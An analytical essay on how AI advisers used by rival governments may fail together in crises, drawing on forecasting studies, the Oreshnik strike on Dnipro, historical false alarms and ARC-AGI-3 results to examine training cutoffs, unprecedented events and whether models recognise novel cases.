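Leaders also ask models what will happen next. In December 2025, President Trump reportedly asked Grok how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured Maduro. An official who was present described this to Time, according to *Trump Asked Grok About Potential Blowback Before Kidnapping Venezuela's President* (Novak, 2026). No search could have found the answer, because the capture was still weeks away.

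Testing a model on such questions is difficult because, if researchers use past events, the model may remember the outcome. Some have tried to get around this by instructing the model to ignore everything after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works by giving nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The outcomes of about 200 were known before the earliest of the models' cutoffs, and those of the other 276 only after the latest.

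The models' Brier scores averaged about 0.11 on the old questions and 0.24 on the new ones. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, so the models did barely better than that once they could not remember the outcome. The new questions were not much harder in themselves, since early forecasts by human Metaculus users scored 0.232 on the old ones and 0.243 on the new.

Telling the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023 closed 48% of the gap. The remaining gap was largest in geopolitics, at 0.111, and smallest in business, at 0.010. Li and colleagues suggest that heavily reported events such as elections are encoded more strongly in a model's weights and are therefore harder to suppress. The new geopolitical questions may also have been harder than the old ones. The human comparison cannot rule this out because it gives only one figure for all subjects.

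The models' written reasoning did not give them away. When Li and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, about 98% of the texts contained no reference to anything after the permitted date, yet the forecasts still benefited from remembered outcomes. One pair of questions shows the difference that memory makes. Asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% and listed the ratifications that had let Finland in. Asked whether a country would sign the Artemis Accords, an American-led agreement on space exploration, in June 2025, it had no outcome to recall. It assumed about one signing a month, calculated

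1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 0.63,

and settled on 67%. No country signed, which gives a Brier score of 0.67² ≈ 0.45. The method was reasonable and the forecast was poor.

So a headquarters that tests its adviser on past crises is partly measuring the adviser's memory. If both sides do this, both will trust their advisers too much in the next crisis. But the models did about as well on new questions as the early human forecasters, so much of the difficulty comes from the questions themselves and would remain if a government went back to human analysts alone. The models also had to reason without the current reports a real adviser would have.

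Li and colleagues' data includes one comparison between an American model, GPT-5.1, and a Chinese one, DeepSeek-V3.2. Questions from the last quarter of 2024 fell after GPT-5.1's cutoff but before DeepSeek-V3.2's. On these, GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 (lower scores are better). On questions later than both cutoffs, the scores were close, at 0.21 and 0.23. DeepSeek-V3.2 therefore had an advantage only when its training data covered events that GPT-5.1's did not. Joint failure depends on whether the two models were wrong about the same questions, which similar averages do not show.

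### Networks without the open web

One objection is that web search already provides a remedy. Consumer chatbots now use it for most questions about current events, and two of the four services got the raid right within hours. A model with good search might rarely have to rely on its memory in a crisis.

The objection is strongest for unclassified work, such as work on GenAI.mil. The American military's secret and top-secret networks have no direct connection to the public web, because one would allow leaks and attacks, so an adviser on these networks cannot run an ordinary web search. A ship or a forward headquarters can also lose its outside connections during fighting.

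The network's own store of documents replaces the web, along with any press reports somebody has copied across. This store can be better than the web, since it may hold a report of a strike before any journalist knows of it, but somebody has to keep it current. Zhang and Choi also tested a system that looked up its answers in a collection of documents as old as its training data. Its accuracy fell from 37.9% to 17.1% between 2018 and 2021, leaving it no better than the model without documents. The outdated documents had also made it more confident, and its calibration error rose from 0.22 to 0.43, much worse than the other model's 0.26.

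Advisers on classified networks also have far fewer users to catch their errors, and those users may be busy with the crisis and cannot post the errors online. When ChatGPT got the raid wrong, journalists and ordinary users publicised the mistake within hours, and OpenAI could respond to it. Marcus argues that the weakness behind that mistake will matter most in military planning, partly because human corrections will be harder to get there.

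### What rival advisers read in common

When both advisers rely on current documents, they can fail together even if their training is entirely different, because both may read the same false report. On the morning of 3 January, any government could read the Associated Press account. If it had been wrong, every adviser that relied on it would have been wrong in the same way. Replacing one of the models would not have helped, and human analysts reading the same report would have made the same mistake.

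Secret intelligence can break this link. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the press account is wrong, and let *a* and *b* be the chances that each side's secret sources correct the error. If each adviser otherwise follows the press, and the two sides' sources are independent, then

joint failure = e × (1 − a) × (1 − b).

Suppose the press is wrong in 20% of cases. If neither adviser has secret sources, both are wrong in that 20%. If one side's secret sources correct half the errors, both advisers are wrong in 10% of cases. If each side's sources independently correct half, both are wrong in 5%. The two sides' sources are seldom fully independent, though. Both may intercept the same misinformed general, for example, which would raise the share above 5%.

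Secret intelligence makes the rival advisers' answers differ most on questions about a government's own actions. On 2 January, American officers could in principle have given their adviser the plan for the raid, while an adviser in Caracas or Beijing had no such plan, so the two could not both have failed to predict the raid. But Venezuela's government and its partners may not yet have decided how they would respond, and until they did, there was no document to steal. Secret sources therefore make less difference between the advisers' estimates of intentions, where the models' priors matter most.

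The advisers must also believe the secret reports they receive. A lone intercept announcing something improbable looks much like the genuine videos that Luo and colleagues' checkers rejected, since it is unusual and its secrecy means a search will find nothing to confirm it. If both sides' advisers discount such reports, they will rely more on the press account and their priors, and separate intelligence will do less to prevent shared errors than the formula suggests. Luo and colleagues tested news videos rather than intelligence reports, so this is a conjecture, but a government could test it by checking whether its adviser believes old intercepts that turned out to be true.

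## Weapons that are absent from the training data

An AI adviser can get news of a missile strike on a city from a cable, but it needs information about the missile to judge the consequences. If the training data doesn't cover that missile, the adviser has to infer its properties from those of weapons the data does cover.

### Reasoning from the nearest known weapon

Suppose a cable describes a new missile that burns solid fuel, launches from a truck and carries several warheads. The missile's name is absent from the model's training data, but many passages there describe other missiles with the same combination of features. If an officer asks how far the new missile flies, the model will probably give a range that fits the most similar missile in its training data. The answer may not show that the model has substituted one weapon for another.

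Human analysts reason in much the same way. Russia first fired its Oreshnik missile on 21 November 2024, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Diploweb's *Possible Portrait of the Russian Oreshnik Missile Fired at Ukraine* compared the missile with the SS-20, a Soviet missile of the 1970s, on the basis of little more than a name and a poor-quality video. Open Nuclear Network's *The Return of the IRBM* pointed to earlier Soviet projects that had turned long-range missiles into shorter-range ones. This method often works because many new weapons are modified old ones, but it fails when a new weapon differs from its predecessors in the feature that matters for the decision.

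When a weapon is absent from its training data, an adviser can get the weapon's performance wrong, including its range and the warning time it allows. It can also misread what the other side means by using the weapon. Or it may have no suitable response to recommend, because it has only learned about responses to other categories of weapon.

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of language models on newly revealed weapons. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) says that earlier military benchmarks mainly test static knowledge or reasoning about scenarios and rarely cover new events. Its own benchmark includes questions about weapons in the news, but the training examples come from the same ten years of news, so its model may already have been trained on text about those weapons. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tested 21 commercial models with 519 prompts on the law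 of war, rules of engagement and military ethics.

The claims below about advisers and Oreshnik are therefore inference, but they would be easy to test. Researchers could give the first day's reports from Dnipro to an openly published model with a cutoff before November 2024, then compare its answers with what analysts later established.

### What anyone had written about Oreshnik

The training data of a model trained before the strike would probably have included "oreshnik" only as the Russian word for a hazel tree. But it could have included a good deal about the RS-26 Rubezh, the missile that Oreshnik was probably based on. *Russia's November 21 Missile Attack on Dnipro* (2025) reprints a study that Rehbein and Swegle wrote from public sources in March 2021. Russia had tested Rubezh successfully five times by 2015. One flight covered 5,700 km, just over the 5,500 km threshold for an intercontinental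 missile, and the others only about 2,000 km. Russia dropped the programme in 2018, but Rehbein and Swegle warned that something similar might reappear. Russian media had also mentioned another missile under development, Kedr.

The War Zone's *The Story of Russia's Secretive RS-26 Intermediate-Range Ballistic Missile* quotes the analyst Pavel Podvig, who in 2017 called Rubezh "in effect an intermediate-range missile", a description that was a good guide to what came in 2024.

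The first reports after the strike contradicted one another. Michigan Public (2024) reports that President Zelenskyy initially suggested the missile was intercontinental, while an American assessment was that it was intermediate-range. The Pentagon said the missile's design was based on Rubezh, and Ukrainian military intelligence said it probably came from the Kedr programme. Vialko reports in *Putin makes another statement about Oreshnik missile* that Putin denied it was a modernised Soviet system. Putin also called the missile hypersonic, but two American officials told Wehner and Friden (2024) that it was not.

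An adviser that retrieved these reports would have had to choose between them. Its prior would have favoured the Rubezh explanation, which CSIS's *Oreshnik*, a profile by a Washington research institute, now describes as likely. In this respect, reasoning from the nearest known weapon would have helped the adviser.

### Errors about performance

An adviser that treated Oreshnik as Rubezh would have overstated its range, which American estimates put at 3,500 to 5,470 km, according to CSIS. The error would hardly matter to European governments, since even the lowest estimate puts most of their capitals within range of a launch from Russian territory.

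Warning time is a more serious problem. The missile reportedly took 15 minutes to cover about 800 km, which suggests to CSIS that Russia fired it on an unusually high path. For a short flight on the path that needs the least energy, a rough formula is

T = √(2R/g),

where R is the distance and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. It ignores air resistance, the Earth's curvature and the time the engines burn. For 800 km it gives about 404 seconds, or just under seven minutes. An adviser that found the 15-minute figure in the press and passed it on as the time available would have overstated it by a factor of about two. Rehbein and Swegle think that the missile may also be able to fly a lower path, which would leave even less time. The error here would come from a true report about the right missile, because a single flight shows only one way of using it.

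Physics can also correct an exaggerated claim. Putin said that the strike had turned the target, a weapons factory, "to dust", but satellite images do not support this, according to Meduza's *Introducing the Oreshnik* (2024). The warheads carried no explosive and relied on their speed. Rehbein and Swegle use a speed of 3,740 metres per second, at which each kilogram carries

½v² ≈ 7 million joules,

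compared with about 4.2 million for a kilogram of TNT. A Russian government website gives the payload as 1.5 tonnes, which would carry the energy of about 2.5 tonnes of TNT. Putin has compared several Oreshniks in one strike to a nuclear weapon, as Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin threatens to use Oreshnik missiles on targets in Kyiv* (2024) reports. Four missiles would deliver the energy of about ten tonnes, at the very bottom of the nuclear range. A model could do this calculation without having read a word about Oreshnik, provided somebody gave it the speed and the mass.

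### Errors about meaning

Before the strike, nearly everything a model could have read about missiles of this type concerned nuclear war. Russia had designed both Rubezh and Kedr to carry nuclear warheads. CSIS believes no country had used a missile with several independently aimed warheads in combat before. Such missiles tend to lack the accuracy for conventional attacks on many military targets, according to *The Oreshnik Ballistic Missile*, an analysis from RUSI, a London defence institute. An adviser that saw only the launch data could therefore have concluded, consistent with its training data, that a nuclear attack was under way.

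Asia Times points out that a defender cannot tell which kind of warhead is coming and might retaliate before it lands. As a precaution against this, Russia notified Washington 30 minutes before the launch through a channel meant to reduce nuclear risks, according to Meduza's *Russia pre-notified Washington about missile strike on Dnipro* (2024). The adviser's estimate would have depended heavily on whether it received that notice in time.

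The message of the strike remained open to dispute even after the facts were established. Rehbein and Swegle see a move away from nuclear threats, because Russia can carry out a conventional threat without breaking the taboo on nuclear use. Asia Times describes continued nuclear ambiguity and warns that the next such attack may carry nuclear warheads. These readings call for different responses, and the missile's range and payload do not establish which is right. An AI adviser that found only one of them would probably sound more certain than the evidence allows.

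### When no known response fits

In the Department of Defense's *Deputy Pentagon Press Secretary Sabrina Singh Holds a Press Briefing*, a reporter asked where the strike stood on the scale of escalation. Singh called the missile "a new type of lethal capability" and then talked about North Korean troops. The strike was a conventional attack by payload, but it was also a nuclear threat if its purpose was to remind NATO that the same missile can carry nuclear warheads. Advice written for a conventional attack may be wrong for a nuclear threat, and vice versa.

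*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on how models handle missing options. The researchers gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios, each with a fixed list of responses. In a crisis, a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. For a sample of prompts, the researchers added "None of the above" and asked for an alternative. The models chose this option in 12 of 64 crisis answers (19%) and 28 of 72 answers on other nuclear questions (39%).

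Most of the 40 alternatives combined listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. This may mean that models are poor at inventing new kinds of response, or that the listed options were adequate. The scenarios came partly from scholarship and data on past crises, for which established responses exist, so they provide little evidence of how models would respond to a weapon without precedent.

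A new category of weapon does not always need a new response. The Pentagon left its nuclear posture unchanged after the Dnipro strike and continued to arm Ukraine. An adviser that recommended no change would have matched what the government did.

### Recent weapons and secret weapons

A later training cutoff can help with a recent weapon, but not with one that is still secret. A model trained on data through the end of 2025 would have a year of articles about Oreshnik.

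Oreshnik was recent and secret, and it is still partly secret. Luftlage's *The Missile That Came In from the Cold* notes that Russia has kept the missile largely out of sight since its first use. American range estimates still differ by almost 2,000 km, and CSIS finds no evidence to confirm speculation that the missile can carry a manoeuvring glide vehicle. A newer model's training data would therefore include the missile's name and history, but the model would have to estimate or leave open many of the figures that a planner needs. The data would also include many repetitions of Putin's claims about the missile, alongside the rebuttals.

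### The false alarms of 1983 and 1995

Warning systems have met inputs they were not prepared for before, in two well-known cases. Neither involved a language model.

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system Oko reported that the United States had launched one intercontinental missile, and then four more. The satellites were built to detect the heat of missile engines, but they had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds at an angle the system's designers had not allowed for. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the alarm false and waited for confirmation instead of passing the warning up the chain of command. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar never detected any.

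On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. The rocket, a four-stage Black Brant XII, was larger than those that usually flew from the site, and on Russian radar it resembled an American missile fired from a submarine. Russian nuclear forces went on high alert for about eight minutes, until tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The equivalent for an AI adviser would be failing to retrieve a document that exists.

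In both cases something harmless was mistaken for the nearest known threat, and further observation exposed the mistake. But two cases cannot show that unfamiliar inputs usually cause alarm. People remember false alarms, while a system that mistook a new weapon for something harmless might leave no record of the error. Today's models have also been trained on accounts of both incidents and, unlike Oko, could suggest a false alarm as an explanation.

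Petrov's method also needs time. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, long enough for radar to confirm or refute a satellite warning. A seven-minute flight would leave far less time to check an adviser's first classification.

### What the owner's adviser can still get wrong

A new weapon is usually new to only one side, although secrecy rules might keep the technical files from the officers who use the owner's AI adviser. The rival may also know something about the weapon. Before the Dnipro strike, the United States had warned Ukraine and its allies that Russia might test an experimental missile, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia pre-notified US of 'Oreshnik' missile strike before attack on Dnipro*. Janes reports that the Pentagon had briefed Kyiv for days about a possible attack. The argument that rival advisers share a blind spot is therefore weak for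 new weapons, although it holds almost automatically for sudden events.

But the owner also needs to know how its rival will interpret the weapon. The technical files do not cover this, and before the weapon's first use there is no record of how any government reacted to it. The rival's interpretation depends partly on what its intelligence services have learned, which the owner can only guess. The files may even mislead the owner's AI adviser. If they state that the warheads are inert, for example, the adviser may assume the rival knows this too.

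This means both advisers can fail together without sharing a gap. Suppose the rival's adviser misreads a new weapon in 20% of cases, and its government acts on the advice. If the owner's adviser always predicts a correct reading, it will be wrong in exactly those cases, so the joint failure rate is also 20%. If it foresees half the misreadings, the rate falls to 10%. The errors coincide because one adviser is trying to predict a government that relies on the other, so they would coincide even if the models shared no training data.

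Similar training could help the owner. The owner could show a copy of its own model only what the rival is likely to see, without the secret files, and ask it what is happening. If the two sides' models reason alike, a mistake by the copy would give the owner some warning that the rival's model might make the same one. The owner could then send a clearer notice or call off the launch. Nobody appears to have tested this either.

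## How models reason about situations without precedent

When no government has faced a situation before, an AI adviser has to predict a government's reaction from cases that are only partly similar, because there is no measured figure for it. An officer who asks the adviser for a missile's range can eventually check the answer against such a figure.

### Sorting a case into a familiar class

When nothing in the training data matches a situation, a model's forecasts often look as if it had sorted the situation into a familiar class and applied that class's usual outcome. As a formula,

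P(outcome) = Σ P(class | reports) × P(outcome | class),

where the sum runs over the classes the model knows.

In the earlier example, a nuclear-armed state loses its early-warning satellites to an unknown attacker. A model could class this as an unattributed attack on infrastructure, which usually leads to protests and an investigation, or as the opening of a nuclear first strike, which in the strategic literature often leads to nuclear retaliation. If the chance of retaliation is 2% in the infrastructure class and 50% in the first-strike class, a model that gives them weights of 90% and 10% estimates the chance at 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.068, or about 7%. A model given the same reports that weights the classes equally estimates it at 26%. Both estimates may be wrong if the situation belongs to neither class.

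The method works for most crises because most of them end in the usual way. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) includes 20 questions about whether conflict events in a country would rise above their earlier level within a set period, and the answer was yes for five. It also includes questions about extreme spikes, none of which occurred. A program that always answered "no" would have been right about every spike question and 75% of the questions about increases, but it would have missed all five increases.

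### Nemkova's test in 22 countries

*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) tested whether models forecast conflicts or merely classify the countries where they happen. The study counted English-language news articles per recorded conflict event in 22 countries from January 2020 to February 2026. Myanmar had 0.29 articles per event and Israel had 63.9. Nemkova called countries with up to two articles per event under-covered and those with more than ten over-covered.

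Two American models, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, had to predict whether deaths from armed conflict in a country over 30 days would exceed 130% of their recent level. They received only the country's name and the period. Nemkova scored them on 660 cases, 30 per country, and 132 of the cases were escalations.

The main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted escalations that happened) with recall (the share of actual escalations that the model predicted):

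F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

It runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if both parts are high. Correct predictions of calm do not count towards it.

Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from under-covered countries. Since 53 of them escalated, its precision was 0.252, its recall was 1 and its F1 score was 0.403. A program that always printed "yes" would have scored the same. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in any of the 120 cases from over-covered countries. It was right 96% of the time but missed all five escalations, four in Iran and one in Israel in October 2023. Nemkova concludes that language models "do not forecast conflict—they categorize it".

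The results for individual countries fit that description. GPT-4o predicted escalation in all 30 cases for each of five countries, including Haiti and Mali, and missed every escalation in Colombia, Ethiopia, Lebanon and Syria.

For comparison, Nemkova fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula that turns numbers into a probability. Its eleven inputs described the recent violence, including the number of deaths and whether the trend was rising, but did not include the country's name. The regression flagged all five escalations in the over-covered countries but also raised 17 false alarms. In a further test, Nemkova also gave the two models the number of conflict events in each of three earlier months.

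| F1 score | Under-covered | Middle | Over-covered | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicting escalation | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 | 0.333 |
| Logistic regression | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 | 0.402 |
| Llama, name and period only | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o, name and period only | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 | 0.333 |
| Llama with event counts | 0.342 | 0.212 | 0.150 | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o with event counts | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.188 | 0.168 |

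The regression had an unfair advantage over models given no recent data. A model given only a country's name and a date after its training cutoff can hardly do better than repeat one answer for that country, and nearly all the test cases fall after GPT-4o's stated cutoff of October 2023. Even so, Llama's answer was a poor one for the under-covered countries, where "no" would have been right three times out of four.

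The test with event counts is more informative. Nemkova reads the lower scores as a sign that the models cannot interpret the numbers, but part of the drop comes from the F1 score, which gives no credit for correctly predicting calm. In the under-covered countries, adding the counts raised Llama's share of correct answers from 25% to 61% and GPT-4o's from 36% to 62%. It also made the models worse at warning of escalations. Of the 53 that occurred, Llama caught 21 and GPT-4o caught 8, down from 32. With the counts, the models stopped giving one answer per country, but their forecasts were still not useful. The counts also left out deaths, the quantity the models had to predict, while the regression included them.

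Language models may be the wrong tool for extrapolating numbers. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, find no established evidence that language models do this more accurately than specialised forecasting models.

Nemkova's two models sometimes made the same errors and sometimes opposite ones. In Myanmar, both predicted escalation in all 30 cases and both were wrong in 27. In Israel, Llama predicted escalation every time and GPT-4o never did, so they were never wrong about the same case. Llama was right about October 2023 only because it predicted escalation in every period. Two advisers that classify countries instead of forecasting can therefore avoid failing together if they put the country in different classes. Results from two American models cannot show whether such errors usually coincide.

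Both models date from 2024 and, unlike current models, do not work through a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Nemkova suspects that uneven news coverage in the training data caused the pattern but had no access to that data.

### More evidence and newer models

A real adviser would receive much more than three event counts. In *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (Nemkova and Indukuri, 2026), the same two models received 60 days of conflict records, economic indicators and the forecasts of two conventional machine-learning programs. They had to predict whether deaths in the following 14 days would rise above 130% of their earlier level. Of 310 cases in five countries, 65 were escalations, and GPT-4o predicted one of them, for an F1 score of 0.028.

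In one study, Llama predicted escalation in Myanmar every time when given only the country's name. In the other, it had the full evidence but predicted none of the country's eight escalations. The studies cover different periods and use different definitions, but the results suggest that a model's prediction depends on how the question is presented as well as on what the model learned about the country.

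GPT-4o's first answer was also easy to change. Asking the model to reflect on its forecast raised its score from 0.028 to 0.272. In another version, the model named the kind of uncertainty it faced and received a matching instruction, such as to compare the sources one by one, which raised the score to 0.328. Instructions chosen at random did about as well, at 0.345. This suggests that GPT-4o benefited from being prompted to revise its first answer, whether or not it had correctly diagnosed the problem. In 12 other countries, however, neither reflection nor matched instructions significantly improved on the first answer.

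*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested somewhat newer models: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They answered 150 yes-or-no prediction-market questions about events after their training cutoffs, 25 in each of six subjects. They did best on geopolitics, with 84 to 88% correct, and worst on finance (40 to 56%) and sport (48 to 60%).

This is compatible with Nemkova's results, despite the apparent contradiction. Market questions about geopolitics are often about whether something dramatic will happen before a deadline, and it usually doesn't. If most of the 25 answers were "no", a model could have scored well by predicting no change. In finance and sport, the usual outcome is often less clear.

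Karkar and Chopra then gave the models up to ten news extracts per question. Accuracy in finance rose for all four models, but accuracy in geopolitics fell slightly for three of them, by one to three questions out of 25, and stayed the same for GPT-5. In one example, a model was asked whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. It correctly answered "no" on the basis of precedent, but changed its answer to "yes" after reading in headlines that such a rise was likely.

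More capable models can make worse forecasts when an established pattern breaks. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, gave about 30 models the rising case numbers from a simulated epidemic and asked them to forecast a range of values for each future date. A public-health measure later brought the numbers down. More capable models tended to give worse forecasts, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and forecast quality. When the numbers grew linearly before a similar drop, the correlation was +0.61. In the epidemic, the more capable models had recognised the accelerating growth and extended it, so their upper estimates were far too high once it stopped.

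Knowing that a trend could break did not always stop a model from extrapolating it. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast prices in Brazil's hyperinflation of the 1980s, it noted that a currency reform could stabilise them but followed the trend anyway. Its middle estimates were about seven million times too high. Telling models what the numbers represented reversed the pattern for COVID-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation.

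A crisis in which strikes double every few days until both sides abruptly stop would have the same shape, but Merrill and colleagues did not test any real crisis between states. Their result also depends on scoring the whole range of a forecast. More capable models did better on yes-or-no questions about a simulated strategy game. A commander might therefore do better to ask the stronger model whether the opponent will attack, but not necessarily how many missiles to expect.

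### ARC-AGI-3 as evidence against the pessimistic view

If models could only sort cases into classes from their training data, they should fail at games whose rules they have never seen. They did fail at such games in March 2026, but in September one model solved most of a test built around them.

ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the test. A model receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a few possible actions, but no instructions or stated goal. It has to work out what the actions do, what counts as winning and how to win, through a series of increasingly difficult levels. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and kept most of the games private. Ten people tried each game, and the designers considered only games that at least two of them completed.

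The score is calculated by dividing the human baseline number of actions by the number the model needs, then squaring the result. If a person needs 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model receives (10/100)² = 1% for that level. A very low score can therefore mean that the model succeeded slowly or that it failed.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March, the best model scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the standard harness, the software that determines what a model can carry over from one move to the next. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that only the 62.7% is comparable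 with the 7.8% that OpenAI's previous model scored.

Astra wrote compact notes on each game's objects and rules and used them to plan its moves. With OpenAI's memory features, it needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence that a current model can work out unfamiliar rules from observation, so Nemkova's findings about GPT-4o are a poor guide to what Astra would do.

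Success at these games may still not carry over to a crisis:

- A player sees the result of every move at once, and many games allow it to undo the move. A government may wait weeks to learn how an opponent understood a warning, and it cannot take back a missile strike.
- The games have fixed rules. Some contain guards that patrol a maze, but the guards do not conceal their plans or change them after studying the player. ARC Prize itself cautions that the test does not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.
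- The designers removed the cultural knowledge that could mislead a player. Reports from a crisis are full of words such as "mobilisation" and "ultimatum", which bring past crises with them.

Developers may also have trained their models on similar puzzles. The Decoder reports that Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game, built from common mechanics, before its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the same genre, though the results don't establish what data Anthropic used. A model that too readily treats a puzzle as a familiar kind makes the same mistake as an adviser that misclassifies a crisis.

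The ability seems most likely to carry over to a long confrontation. After ten naval patrols, an adviser has ten observations of how the opponent reacts, from which it can infer what provokes a response. On the first morning of a crisis it has none, and the commander may be unwilling to experiment. Researchers could test this with wargames whose rules depart from historical patterns, showing the opponent's responses to some models but not others.

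### The human record

Human forecasters also rely on precedent. On 19 September 1962, an American intelligence estimate judged it unlikely that the Soviet Union would base nuclear missiles in Cuba, partly because it had never placed such weapons abroad in this way. An American spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October. In 1973, Israeli military intelligence took Egypt's build-up along the Suez Canal to be largely an exercise. A similar build-up that spring had passed without war, but this time Egypt attacked.

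American agencies correctly warned of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, while several European governments doubted it would happen. The agencies had detailed intelligence about Russian plans, so they did not have to rely on what Russia had usually done. But they wrongly expected Kyiv to fall quickly, and Russian plans were a poor guide to that question.

Famous cases like these cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. Forecasting tournaments provide better statistics, but mostly about ordinary events. The largest, which American intelligence funded from 2010, had more than 9,000 participants and 600 questions, according to *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026). Somebody had to write each question in advance, so none could cover an event that nobody had imagined. Tournaments therefore cannot show how well people predict the events that matter most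 here.

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), which tests models on the Middle East war of 2026, cites research in which expert forecasters were ahead of language models in 2024 on questions that people had thought to ask. Ordinary forecasters may not have that lead, since Li and colleagues' models roughly matched early forecasts by Metaculus users. Models may also underreact to some reports and overreact to others. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* cites a finding that they revise their forecasts too cautiously when new evidence arrives, but Karkar and Chopra's tariff example shows the opposite error.

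Human staffs can also struggle with the same situations, but they include people who classify the same evidence differently. In the late summer of 1962, John McCone, the director of the CIA, suspected that the Soviet Union was sending nuclear missiles to Cuba. He reasoned that the anti-aircraft missiles already arriving there must be meant to protect something valuable, whereas the official estimate was based on what the Soviet Union had done before.

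A staff that asks one model for one estimate would not hear dissent like McCone's. It could instead ask the model to assume its first classification is wrong and explain the same reports another way. Nemkova and Indukuri's random instructions suggest that even crude prompting can change a model's first answer, although their results from other countries give little reason to expect the next answer to be better.

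## Whether an adviser can tell that a case is new to it

A wrong estimate does less harm if it comes with a warning that the adviser has little basis for it. The advisers mislead both governments only if both are wrong and neither gives a warning. Suppose both are wrong in 20% of novel cases, and each gives a warning in 60% of those cases. If the warnings are independent, the advisers mislead both governments in 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 3.2% of novel cases. If the same cases trigger both warnings, the figure is 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%.

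A warning system can miss a novel case or raise a false alarm about a familiar one. Making it more sensitive reduces the misses but adds false alarms.

### Comparing dates

The simplest check compares the date of an event with the adviser's training cutoff and warns if the event is later. Models often misstate their cutoffs, but ordinary software can make the comparison using the cutoff date stated by the developer. For many open models, the code that formats a user's message also inserts today's date automatically, as Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) describe in *The Date You Didn't Set*.

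A model may be told the date and still not use it consistently. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) told small open models what year it was, then asked them for the current year and checked which verb they would put after a phrase such as "In 2024 there". "Was" implies that 2024 is over, while "is" or "will" implies that it is not. Across 351 target years, the instruction changed the stated year as intended 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by the verbs only 1.7% of the time. An adviser could therefore print the right date at the top of an assessment and still treat the months since its cutoff as the future, although larger models may handle this better.

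An odd date can also cause false alarms. Zahran and colleagues searched for dates that would disrupt six models. Dates far from the present lowered the accuracy of two of Meta's Llama 3 models by up to 36.5 percentage points on questions unrelated to the date, mostly because the models refused to answer. A military adviser would receive such a date only through a fault, so the risk is minor.

The bigger problem with checking dates against the training cutoff is that all current events fall after it, so the check would flag a routine patrol as well as an unprecedented attack. It can prompt the software to fetch current documents, but it cannot show which of today's cases is unlike anything in the training data.

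### Declining to answer

A model may also detect that it has no information about an event. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) describes a check in which researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini about 20 events. The model placed eight of them after its cutoff and recalled no specific facts about them. It rated its confidence at 1 out of 5 for those eight and at 4 for the other 12. The researchers relied on the model's own reports and did not inspect its training data.

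Pęzik and colleagues provide larger numbers. They recorded how often models declined to answer questions about news events, after instructing them not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if they did not know.

| Model | Declined, before the first drop in knowledge | Declined, after the last drop |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.7% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4 | 6.5% | 77.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.9% | 32.2% |
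| Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model | 0.4% | 12.6% |

Among the Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3.1 declined 85% of questions after its last drop, GLM-4.5 72% and Kimi K2 67%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o each declined 99%. Some refusals about earlier events are false alarms, but others are correct, because no model remembers everything in its training data.

On these figures, Grok 4 attempted 23% of the questions it should have declined, and DeepSeek-V3.1 attempted 15%. If the models' choices were independent, there would be about a 3.5% chance that both attempted a question about an event unknown to them. If they tended to attempt the same questions, that chance could reach 15%.

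The instruction probably made a large difference. Llama 3.3 70B declined 96% of the later questions in this test, but only about half in the experiment by Slocum and colleagues. The questions differed too, so the instruction may not explain the whole gap.

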